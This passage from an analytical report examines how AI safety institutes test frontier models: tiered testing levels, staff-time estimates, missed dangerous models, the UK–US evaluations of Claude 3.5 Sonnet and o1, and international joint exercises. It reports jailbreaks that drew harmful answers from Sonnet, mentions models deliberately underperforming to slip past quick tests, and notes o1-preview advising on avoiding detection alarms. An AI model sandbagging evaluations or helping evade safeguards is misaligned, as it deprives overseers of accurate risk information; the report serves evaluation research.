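Small gains can also add up without triggering expert review. Suppose a model must score ten points higher than the previous one to reach level 2, and four models in a row each gain six points. None reaches level 2, but the fourth scores 24 points higher than the model that experts examined. The institute could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that reached level 2.

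### Whether the scheme is still in use

The AI Security Institute called the scheme a "pilot approach" and the levels its "ideal end state", so it was not claiming that every model already went through them. It is unclear whether the institute follows the levels now. Beaumont doesn't mention them in his review of 2025, where he gives the number of models tested but not how many had intensive testing. The institute doesn't mention them in its June 2026 announcement of the Engineering Playbook either. No title or summary on its blog up to 26 October 2026 announces that it has revised or dropped them.

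The institute still uses all the methods in the table, so it may well decide internally in much the same way. But the durations date from 2024, and some are probably too short for the long agent tests it has added since.

Developers had arrived at a similar arrangement by 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons take days and are often enough for a model that is only a small improvement. If a model is close to a worrying level of capability, a fuller assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings need more investigation. These times are close to UK AISI's estimates, which suggests that the estimates were realistic for the methods of the time. Like UK AISI, the Forum would not run an uplift study on every model, but it suggests running them periodically to assess risk across the field.

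### Estimating the staff time

The table gives the time each level takes, but an institute also has to know how many people each level occupies. A simple formula gives the total:

W = n(a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃)

W is the work in a year, in person-weeks, and n is the number of releases. Each a is the number of person-weeks that a level adds for one model. p₂ and p₃ are the shares of all releases that reach levels 2 and 3. A model that reaches level 3 has already been through level 2, so it counts towards both shares.

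The AI Security Institute's 2024 description doesn't say how many staff each level needs, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose level 1 takes three people a week and a half, level 2 takes eight people the same time, and level 3 takes eight people four weeks. Suppose also that 20 models arrive in a year, of which eight reach level 2 and two reach level 3. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports a slightly lower total of 16 models evaluated by UK AISI by November 2024.

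| Level | Models in the year | Person-weeks per model | Total person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| All levels | | | 250 |

A team of 12 testers, each working 44 weeks a year, provides 528 person-weeks. The 20 models need less than half of that, so the team looks more than large enough.

But if five of those models arrive in the same four-week month and all need level 2, they will take 82.5 person-weeks, at 16.5 each for the two levels. Twelve people can supply only 48 in that time. Even if the five models moved up at the usual rates, they would need 62.5. A team can have plenty of capacity over a year and still be overwhelmed in a busy month. With six large models in September 2026 alone, a month like this is quite realistic.

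The real delay could be longer than these totals. If level 2 needs eight people, a team of 12 can do it for only one model at a time. After a week and a half of automated tests on the first models, level 2 for five models in a row would take seven and a half weeks, so the last results would arrive about nine weeks after the start. The formula also treats testers as interchangeable, but the biologists on the team can't do much to help if all five models raise concerns about hacking.

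Staffing for the busiest month would require 21 testers, and the year's ordinary demand would use only about 27 per cent of their time. They could spend the rest writing new tasks and collecting baselines between releases. An institute could also keep the smaller team and borrow researchers from other projects during a busy month. But if it did this often, those projects would fall behind, including some that produce the tests for the next models.

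The comparison with earlier models might reduce the demand for expert time. If the team examines the strongest of the five models first, the other four may no longer count as an improvement over the best model examined so far. But developers don't always release their strongest model first, and the team may not know which model is strongest until it has run the automated tests on all five.

Faster progress would use up the spare capacity even if releases were evenly spaced. If 80 per cent of models reached level 2 and 30 per cent reached level 3, the same 20 releases would need 474 person-weeks.

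### Models that wrongly pass level 1

The formula does not account for mistakes. The main risk in the scheme is that a dangerous model does badly in the automated tests, so no expert ever looks at it. In 2024, the AI Security Institute said a key open question was how far results from one level of testing can stand in for those from a higher level. It specifically mentioned false negatives, which here are dangerous models that the quick tests fail to flag.

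One likely cause is a low token limit, which hides the abilities of newer models most. Raising the limit makes level 1 slower and more expensive, which is a problem because level 1 is supposed to be quick. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Automated tests can also miss a new kind of ability because nobody has written a task for it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of models learning to operate a computer. It advises developers to have specialists consider whether such an ability changes the risks, even if the model looks less capable on the usual tests.

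Suppose level 1 catches 80 per cent of the models that should concern the institute. If four of the year's 20 models are concerning and level 1's mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of them is about 59 per cent.

In the example, 12 models never go beyond level 1, and on average 0.8 of them would be concerning. A clean result at level 1 therefore reduces the chance that a model is concerning from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, which is useful but not very reassuring if the concern is a biological weapon.

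Mistakes can happen at Level 2 too. If each level catches 80 per cent of the models that ought to move up, only 64 per cent of those that need a full expert team will get one.

An institute that follows the scheme strictly can't find out whether the real figure is 80 per cent or much lower. If experts see only the models that level 1 flags, they can count the false alarms but not the misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to patients whose first test was positive. To measure the misses, experts have to examine some models that passed level 1.

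### Lowering the trigger

The simplest remedy is to send more models to level 2. The AI Security Institute raised the possibility of making lower-level tests easier than the dangerous task itself. If a model fails an easy version of a task, it probably can't do the hard version, so testers can stop there with more confidence. Partial marks also help, because they show how close a model came to succeeding.

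The drawback is more false alarms. In the example, raising the share that reaches level 2 from 40 to 60 per cent would add 48 person-weeks and bring the year's total to 298. The team has enough staff time for that over a year, but the extra work would fall within the testing window, when staff are already busiest.

A lower trigger also does little to catch a model that fails on purpose or can't use its tools properly, since that model may fail the easy tests too. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that an unexpectedly low score sometimes lead to more testing, just as a high one does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, suggests two responses to deliberate underperformance. Testers can find a way to elicit the model's real ability, or use a cautious upper estimate of what it would have scored if it had tried.

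### Random expert checks

An institute could also pick some of the models that pass level 1 at random and give them level 2 anyway. If it checks a share q of them, the extra work is:

n(1 − p₂) × q × a₂

In the example, 12 models pass. Checking a quarter of them means three extra models a year at 12 person-weeks each. These 36 person-weeks raise the total by about 14 per cent, from 250 to 286. Any model that turned out to need level 3 would add another 32 person-weeks.

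If one in 15 of the passing models is concerning, three checks a year would find a missed model about once every five years, even if level 2 never made a mistake. The checks would also be a slow way to measure how well level 1 works. If nine checks over three years found no missed models, the share of concerning models among those that passed could still be as high as 28 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent bound.

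Checking all 12 would work much better. It would add 144 person-weeks, bringing the total to 394 of the 528 available. With these numbers, the team could give each of the year's models some expert attention, though not always before release. It would make sense to do most of the checks after release, in quieter weeks.

A team with less time could focus on doubtful cases, for example by checking half of the models that only just passed and a tenth of those that passed easily. If it chooses at random within each group, it can still estimate the overall rate of misses by counting each miss in the first group as two and each miss in the second as ten. The estimate would be very imprecise with so few models, but the team would be more likely to catch a dangerous one.

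OpenAI combines quick and slow tests in a similar way. Its 2025 framework calls for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and for "periodic deeper dives" that check whether those tests are valid. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the deep dives as led by experts. Because these checks are periodic, they can find faults in the automated tests even when those tests haven't flagged a model. An outside institute could run similar checks fairly easily on models that are already public.

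### Following up after release

UK AISI's tests of released models can also catch models that wrongly passed level 1. After release, testers have time for expert sessions or an uplift study, and they can use the attacks and scaffolds that outsiders have published by then.

If experts find a serious problem in a closed model after release, the developer can still strengthen its safeguards or restrict who may use it, though somebody may already have used the model to do harm. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so an institute that has access before then should be quicker to send such a model to experts.

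### When the window is too short for the levels

A more practical objection is that the levels take longer than many institutes get. Running level 1 and then level 2 could take up to four weeks, and level 3 needs several more. UK AISI's published testing windows for Anthropic models range from three working days to eight days. According to miclchen, Anthropic said the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice".

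If testers have only three days, they may not learn that a model deserves expert attention until they have no time left for it. Even 20 business days, the period suggested by the EU's code of practice, would only just cover levels 1 and 2 at their longest, leaving no time for level 3.

The AI Security Institute says developers should allow enough time for the levels, but it can't compel them to. It also prepares its tests and draft reports in advance, so level 1 can take little longer than the few days needed to run it. Preparation helps less at level 2, where much of the work is adapting prompts and attacks to the new model. Some of the remaining work could be done on proxy models or after release.

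Better software could make level 1 quicker. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that in trials on public question sets and writing tasks, the institute's optstop tool cut 57 to 97 per cent of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. The savings would probably be smaller for a cyber range that gets only ten attempts. Stopping early is riskiest when a model hardly ever succeeds, because one rare success may be the most important result of the test. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent.

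Testers can also start levels 1 and 2 at the same time, but they then have to decide before the window opens which models get experts, when much of the evidence comes from the developer. If UK AISI assigned experts based on a company's own test results and the company had underestimated its model, the institute could overlook the same danger. The random checks would partly protect against this.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also gain time by installing safeguards strong enough for the worst result they consider plausible, then releasing the model to a limited group while detailed tests continue. This could suit a model such as Gemini 4 Argon, which UK AISI was testing during its restricted release. Several weeks of restricted release could be enough for level 2 and perhaps level 3.

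A limited release mainly reduces the risk that people with few resources will misuse the model, since most of them can't get it. It gives less protection against a model that acts harmfully on its own, or against a capable state that steals the weights. The Forum warns that both dangers can exist before any release. Expert tests for those risks would have to begin during development, well before the testing windows UK AISI has usually had.

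## What the two joint UK–US reports show about depth

Around the time UK AISI published its three levels, it was testing new models with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which was renamed in June 2025. The two joint reports from this work list many of the tests task by task, so they show how deeply small teams tested models in a short period of access. The scores are long out of date. The models of 2024 struggled with hacking tasks meant for people in their first years in the profession, while in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in most of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

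The first report covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024 under the same name as its June version. The second covers o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both companies received the institutes' findings before release, but US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary of the first report, came out four weeks after the launch. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out 13 days after o1. Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI also mentioned it in the o1 system card, but noted that the results were "not included in this report".

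The testing was only partly joint. Each institute ran its own tests, but the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the testing as parallel and puts "joint" in quotation marks.

### The working cycle

In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI describe five steps:

1. Staff tried out early versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks.
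2. They read the results by hand, looking for faults that might be holding the model back.
3. They fixed the prompts and the test environments.
4. They ran the full set of tests.
5. They reviewed the results and wrote the report.

In the final review, UK AISI also found that changes to its testing systems had made one of the agent's tools time out, and that some agents had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was unclear. The institute repaired the tool and counted those flags as correct. Both decisions were reasonable because neither fault was related to hacking skill. But staff made them after the full run, which slightly weakens the separation between practice tasks and scored tasks.

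In UK AISI's software tests, agents did not attempt every task the planned number of times. Some attempts were also recorded as "incomplete", with no indication of whether the agent or the equipment had failed. UK AISI believed it had dealt with most of these problems but warned that any that remained might bias the scores.

The cycle took longer for o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received an early version that made mistakes when it called tools and formatted its output. Staff adjusted the prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors, but problems remained after the full run. Staff then went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and repeated the full run.

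### Who tested what

| Area | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | UK AISI | 47 tasks, plus hand probing of three | 47 tasks |
| Cyber | US AISI | 40 Cybench tasks, ten attempts each | The same, plus specialists' review of transcripts |
| Biology | US AISI | Five of eight LAB-Bench question sets | The same five, plus 200 questions in open form |
| Biology | UK AISI | Results withheld | Results withheld |
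| Software and AI development | US AISI | Nine of 13 MLAgentBench tasks, five attempts each | Results for eight tasks, ten attempts each |
| Software and AI development | UK AISI | Results for 14 groups of tasks | Results for 17 groups of tasks |
| Safeguards | Both | Several jailbreaks | No tests reported |

Cybench is a public collection of challenges from professional hacking competitions. LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. In MLAgentBench, an agent has to improve another AI model. A score of 0 per cent means no improvement, and 100 per cent means the agent matched the best human result.

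The institutes compared each new model with several that were already public. These are the main results:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's easiest cyber tasks (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI's next level of cyber tasks (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Cybench (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench (average) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
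| UK AISI's software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI's general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

UK AISI rated its cyber tasks on a scale that runs up to the skills of a well-resourced state. The lowest level suits a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and the next suits an apprentice with one to three years in the field. In the Sonnet test, 43 of the 47 tasks belonged to these two levels, and none to the two levels for states. The tests also left out three of the nine areas of cyber skill that UK AISI considered relevant: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure.

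Cybench had harder tasks. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge, and the tested models solved none of the 16 that had taken more than 75 minutes. The hardest had taken almost 25 hours. The low Cybench scores therefore show a fairly clear limit for these models in this setup, while UK AISI had too few hard tasks to find one.

The biology tests covered general research skills and included no questions about weapons. With software tools for handling DNA sequences, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about those sequences and about as well on reading data tables. It did significantly worse than the experts on three other question sets. US AISI also ran the remaining three LAB-Bench sets without tools, but only to replicate the original benchmark.

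US AISI tested o1 a little more deeply by rewriting 200 of the DNA questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, but many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 when the answer key had 379. Someone planning an experiment might still find such an answer useful, so automatic marking probably understated how much o1 could help.

US AISI also asked o1 each of the 33 questions about DNA cloning 20 times and took its most common answer. This brought o1 up to the level of human experts. Because of the cost, US AISI didn't do the same for the 600 sequence questions, which would have required 12,000 answers per model instead of 660.

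### Three tasks by hand

Sonnet made roughly 2,700 automated attempts at agent tasks across the two institutes. UK AISI reports probing by hand three tasks that the model had failed on its own. The experts used the hints and corrections described earlier to find the least help the model would need to succeed.

| Task | Difficulty | What Sonnet managed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Place | Practitioner to expert | Consistently found two of three weaknesses | Exploiting the cryptographic weakness, even with hints |
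| Cookie Injection | Apprentice | Sometimes suggested the right weakness | Writing a working attack, even with the strategy and part of the code |
| DNS Cache Poisoning | Apprentice | Found every device on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task | Carrying out the plan |

The automated scoring recorded each of these tasks only as a failure. Probing by hand showed that the model was better at spotting a weakness or planning an attack than at carrying it out, so it might still help someone who can write attack code but doesn't know where to aim it. Three tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, but the probing did show that a couple of hints would not have turned these failures into successes.

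The full report on o1 contains no comparable hand-probing results. Its summary lists "qualitative probing" among US AISI and UK AISI's methods, so an expert may have examined the model as it worked. The report does mention extra testing of o1-preview, an earlier version, which could warn users when a hacking technique might set off an alarm and advise them on how to avoid it. UK AISI reasonably inferred that o1 could probably do the same, because it did better than o1-preview on automated tasks in that area.

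o1 did get another kind of expert attention. Specialists from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts of its attempts at Cybench. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses would mean for real attacks. Reading transcripts takes less access time than hand probing because experts can do it after the run has finished. But they can't give the agent a hint to see what it would do next. The institutes published the scores without the specialists' detailed opinions, so outsiders can't tell how much the review added.

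### Testing safeguards with old attacks

Both institutes tried jailbreaks on Sonnet. They mostly reused attacks that were public or that UK AISI had developed for the June version, with few or no changes.

Without a jailbreak, 98 per cent of Sonnet's answers to US AISI's harmful requests got the lowest of five marks for helpfulness. With any one of four jailbreaks, at least half got one of the two highest marks. UK AISI's main attack got Sonnet to comply with 78 per cent of one set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 98 per cent within five attempts. The attack did not seem to make the model less capable, since its score on a difficult science test hardly changed.

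The weakness of the safeguards was probably the firmest finding in either report, because the attacks worked so often that a few days' testing could reveal it. If every attack had failed, the institutes would have learned much less, since a better attack might still have worked. One exploratory attack was less effective on the new Sonnet than on the June version, and a team that had tried only that attack might have concluded that the safeguards had improved.

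The marking was also accurate enough to support a finding of such a large effect. US AISI compared its automated marker with staff marks on 50 answers. The two agreed exactly on 32 and were within one mark of each other on 47. For each combination of model, question set and attack, UK AISI staff checked at least 80 answers that its marker had classed as compliant, or all of them if there were fewer. Staff agreed with the marker more than 90 per cent of the time.

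US AISI and UK AISI don't explain why they reported no safeguard tests for o1, but the version they received lacked some of the safeguards planned for public release, so a successful jailbreak would have been hard to interpret.

### Five tasks against four

The new version of Sonnet solved five of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level tasks (36 per cent) and the June version solved four (29 per cent), so the apparent improvement comes from a single task.

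The standard error is a measure of how much a score would typically vary if the institute had drawn a different set of similar tasks. For a share p of n tasks it is roughly:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 5/14 and n = 14, the standard error is 0.128, or about 13 percentage points, while the gap between the two versions is only seven points. A 95 per cent confidence interval for Sonnet's score runs from about 13 to 65 per cent, so the result is compatible with a model that solves anywhere from one in eight such tasks to nearly two in three.

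Both versions attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than one between separate samples. Even so, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the new version would have had to solve at least six tasks that the old one failed, without failing any that the old one solved. With separate samples, the institute would have needed around 670 tasks in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of seven percentage points.

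More attempts at the same 14 tasks would show how reliably a model does those tasks, but not how it would do on others.

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including everything the other models solved, against 14 for the new Sonnet. Four extra tasks fall short of the six needed for statistical significance, so we can't be confident that o1 was better at hacking challenges in general. But o1 solved three cryptography tasks that no other model solved, one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the third only once. Ten successes against none is far too big a gap to be luck, so o1 almost certainly had some ability that the other models lacked, at least for that task. The single success is much weaker evidence, because another ten attempts might well have produced none.

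### When Sonnet took the tests again

The institutes used Sonnet as a reference model in the o1 report, so we can compare its scores from the two occasions.

| Test | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 13 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Cybench, average success rate | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| UK AISI's easiest cyber tasks | 90% | 90% |
| UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks | 5 of 14 | 6 of 13 |
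| MLAgentBench | 57% | 49% |
| UK AISI's software engineering tasks | 66% | 67% |

Some scores hardly changed, but others changed by about as much as the gaps between models. On Cybench, Sonnet had been one task behind the best reference model, and that gap disappeared in the second test. Its MLAgentBench score fell by eight points, nearly all of its earlier nine-point lead over the best reference model.

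Part of the change might come from the model itself, because the institutes first tested a pre-release version of Sonnet. That can't explain the change in the June version's results, because that version was already public and had a fixed date stamp. The first report lists four cyber tasks that the new Sonnet solved and the June version failed. In the second report, the June version solved three of them, including SQL Injection 3. That was the only apprentice-level task of the four, so the five-to-four lead may have depended on it. The apparent advantage came from chance or from changes in the test setup, and another ten attempts removed most of it.

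The setup changed most for MLAgentBench. US AISI raised the limit from 60 messages to 100 but capped the total time an agent could spend running tools at 120 minutes, whereas the first test in theory allowed ten hours. US AISI listed nine tasks for the second test but gave results for only eight, leaving out one on predicting house prices.

The missing task doesn't explain the fall, because scores also fell on the eight tasks that appear in both reports. On those, the new Sonnet dropped from about 58 to 49 per cent and the June version from 44 to 30. The cap on tool time is a plausible cause, because the June version had used 89 minutes on average in the first test and some attempts must have run much longer. The institutes don't offer an explanation, but they warn that their error bars leave out the effect of changing the agent's design. This comparison suggests that such effects can be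 as large as the differences the institutes were trying to measure.

The reports also contain some slips. The report on o1 gives the model's score on apprentice-level tasks as 46 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another. There were 13 such tasks, so 36 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of them. US AISI and UK AISI used the lower figure in their public summary, so its readers would think o1 was behind Sonnet when the two may have been level.

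The Sonnet report gives the best reference score on MLAgentBench as 48 per cent in the text but 46 per cent in the table of results. The same table gives GPT-4o an average of 22.5 per cent, although its nine scores average 34. These errors don't change the main conclusions, but they are the kind a hurried team makes, and checking would have taken much less time than another round of tests.

### Halving the number of messages

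US AISI stopped each Cybench attempt after 100 messages. To see whether this limit mattered, it counted how many attempts would have succeeded under lower limits. With a limit of 50 messages, Sonnet's average success rate would have been less than one percentage point lower. Sonnet made 400 attempts, so at most three of them succeeded after the 50th message. A limit of 15 messages would have reduced the score significantly.

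US AISI and UK AISI cautiously suggested that allowing more than 100 messages might have only a modest effect. That was a fair reading for this model with this scaffold, but it doesn't show that Sonnet was close to the best it could do. An agent that keeps repeating a failed approach will gain little from another hundred messages. The extra messages could help much more if a different scaffold made the agent review its mistakes, start again or divide the problem among several agents.

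The finding did not apply well even to the next model, o1. With more messages, o1 kept solving challenges after the other models had begun to level off. The 100-message limit may therefore have held o1 back, as low token limits did with later models.

The institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. They acknowledged that the models might have done better with more time, more attempts or a different agent design. Some real attackers could provide all three.

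### What more time would have added

Both reports have sections on how to improve the tests. UK AISI described the limits of its testing most directly in its part of the o1 report, where it wrote that time constraints and other limitations prevented it from assessing the "ceiling of capabilities". With more time, it would have done more elicitation and more probing by hand.

However, much of what the institutes wanted would not have required a longer testing window. The table sorts their suggestions by when the work could be done.

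| Improvement | When testers could do it |
|---|---|
| Try several scaffolds and adapt them to the model | Mostly while they have access |
| Probe more tasks by hand | While they have access |
| Develop stronger jailbreaks | Partly before, partly during access |
| Read more transcripts | After each run |
| Write harder tasks and cover missing areas of cyber skill | Before access |
| Collect better human baselines | Before access |
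| Run uplift studies, including in laboratories | Usually after release |
| Monitor how people use and misuse the model | After release |

An extra week with Sonnet would have helped most with elicitation. The institutes used one basic agent design, and UK AISI did not adapt it to either model's performance on particular cyber tasks. Its early repairs had already raised Sonnet's scores, so it suspected that more work would raise them further. The extra week would not have made up for a lack of tasks at the level of a state attacker, which UK AISI considered inherently difficult to prepare because of these attackers' skill and resources.

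Reading more transcripts would also have helped. When UK AISI staff examined Sonnet's attempts to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, they saw that it tried a wider variety of solutions than other models but never tested its programs on a small part of the data first. These details show how the model might improve, which its score of zero successes in ten attempts doesn't. UK AISI did not read all the transcripts from its shorter tasks or from those that take an expert up to four hours. It warned that some apparent failures might have been good solutions with formatting errors.

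The institutes started on their own list within weeks. The Sonnet report suggested asking open questions in biology, and US AISI then tried this with o1. The institutes also planned more extensive tests after release, which their agreements with the companies allowed.

### Could the results inform a release decision?

In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They describe the findings as preliminary and partial, and say that judging the size and likelihood of a risk would require other evidence.

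A critic might reasonably ask what the tests were for, then, since the companies were about to decide on release. The nearest published criticism concerns UK AISI's earlier test of the June version. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the institute had only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. A tester with so little access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would find later with more time and better methods. The inference about access rests mostly on what Anthropic didn't mention. But the institutes also wrote that users would probably find further ways to improve the models' performance and, in Sonnet's case, to get round its safeguards.

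The criticism is strongest when a model does badly. On one large group of tasks involving faulty software tools, o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 73 per cent for the older o1-preview. The real difference in capability is probably not that large, and the institutes warned that a version of o1 better adapted to using tools might do better on many tests, so the low scores should not have been used to justify releasing it.

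High scores are more informative. If Sonnet had solved 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges instead of 13, chance could not plausibly have explained the result, and Anthropic would have had good reason to pause while experts investigated. The institutes had also tuned their agents particularly for the two versions of Sonnet, which was unfair to the other companies' models but made the tests more likely to reveal any big jump. Even with so few tasks, the tests were quite useful as an early warning of a large change in the skills they covered. They could not have detected a small but important improvement, or any change in social engineering or the other areas they left out.

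Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* went further than the institutes, arguing that the Sonnet results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. The evidence on safeguards supports concern, because both institutes got harmful answers with old attacks. But they found this consistent with earlier research on other public models, so it was hardly a reason to hold back Sonnet alone. The alarm about biology goes beyond the evidence. Sonnet slightly outperformed experts on one set of multiple-choice questions, and US AISI wanted laboratory studies before judging how such a skill would affect what people could do.

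Anthropic and OpenAI both released their models, and neither report states whether the findings changed anything before release. The institutes set no score at which they would have advised a delay. A company could therefore treat the same results as reassuring or worrying, depending on what it had already decided to look for.

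## Sharing the work between institutes, agencies and contractors

When the British and American institutes tested Sonnet and o1 together in 2024, both tested hacking skills, but the published biology results came only from the American institute. They therefore divided some of the work and duplicated some of it, and these two arrangements affect throughput very differently. Institutes can also share software and tasks but do all their testing separately.

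| Arrangement | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the subjects | Staff time and expert hours while the institutes have access | Agreeing who tests what, and relying on another government's results |
| Repeating the same test | No time, though it may expose a mistake | Twice the work, and effort to match the settings |
| Sharing tools and tasks | Months of preparation | Adapting and maintaining them, and the risk of sharing their faults |

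Institutes can test many more models with the same staff only if they divide the subjects between them. Suppose a full test covers four subjects and each takes six person-weeks. Two institutes working separately would each need 24 person-weeks per model. If each took two subjects and spent two person-weeks on coordination, each would need only 14, so they could test about 70 per cent more models. But both would need access to the same model at about the same time, because if only one had it, half the subjects would go untested.

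### What became of the UK–US partnership

Britain and the United States agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop shared testing methods and infrastructure and to explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They went beyond this plan by testing Sonnet and o1 before either model was public.

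The memorandum provides for sharing information only where national laws and contracts permit it. A developer's contract with one institute could therefore stop that institute from sharing its results with the other, so the institutes may need the developer's consent, as well as both governments', to divide subjects between them.

The o1 report of December 2024 appears to be the two institutes' last joint report on a model they had tested before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which is closer to the original commitment in the memorandum.

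Most of their results now reach the public separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes CAISI's tests of the model's biology and hacking skills and UK AISI's attack on its cyber safeguards. UK AISI published its own findings on Mythos Preview. The website of the American centre, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's own assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

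The institutes may still be coordinating privately. On GPT-5.5, for example, they seem to have done largely different work, which would be a sensible division if they planned it. But outsiders can't tell whether they planned it, or whether either institute checked the other's results.

### The international exercises

The wider network of institutes, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also run joint exercises. Members confirmed a new name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

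*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did in its three published exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | US, UK and Singapore | Included results in Swahili and Yoruba |
| February 2025 | Singapore (language tests) | Safeguards of two models in ten languages, with a separate cyber strand |
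| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members compared tools and methods there, and that they completed their first guidance on best practice at the same time.

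*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests of February 2025. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with translated prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking. The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language judged the answers.

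Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The automated marker was also less reliable than its English results suggested, and it disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the marker accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute without Japanese or Telugu speakers would probably have missed this.

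The third exercise was more complicated because the models had to carry out tasks as agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each language. For instance, an agent might have to refuse to obtain a fake passport, or ignore an instruction hidden in a file to send out private data. One model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent.

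To prepare, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would leave in English. When a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. The agent might then look incapable or, if the task was harmful, even safe, because it couldn't finish.

Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors for an exercise with only two main models in each half. Routine testing would be very inefficient with that many people per model. However, the institutes were mainly studying how to test agents, and they can reuse many of the translations.

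### How far results differ between institutes

In the language exercise, Japan and Australia independently repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings, on slightly different computing setups. Vij and colleagues judged repeat runs in English and Japanese sufficiently consistent. The exercises could have shown how much a model's score depends on which institute tests it, but their main findings include no direct comparison between institutes.

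UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office were the three members that ran the hacking tests in the agent exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's part. All three used the same two sets of tasks, Cybench and the easier Intercode, and agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task with 2.5 million tokens each. Each institute then changed different settings. Seah and colleagues compare the models and the settings, but not the institutes' baseline scores.

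Their results suggest how disagreements could arise. On Intercode, one model's average score fell by about 39 per cent when testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other model was much less sensitive. Two institutes using different temperatures might therefore agree about one model and disagree badly about the other. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, so someone who read only that list would adjust the wrong one.

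Even institutes working from the same run can report different figures. In the fraud and data-leak tests, one model's pass rate in English is 57.1 per cent in the Canadian chapter and 60 per cent in the French chapter. The chapters' figures for the other model match, so this may be a slip. The gap of about three percentage points is only four or five tasks out of 156, but an institute could easily mistake a gap that small for a real difference between two models.

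When the American institute repeated a test on MLAgentBench in 2024 with different limits on the agent, Sonnet's score changed by eight points. Institutes that want to compare scores therefore have to agree on test conditions such as these limits, as well as on the questions.

Repeating the same tasks at a second institute adds little statistical precision. In the agent exercise, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten more attempts at another institute would not have helped much. A second institute is more useful for finding faults in the setup, especially if it builds its own version independently.

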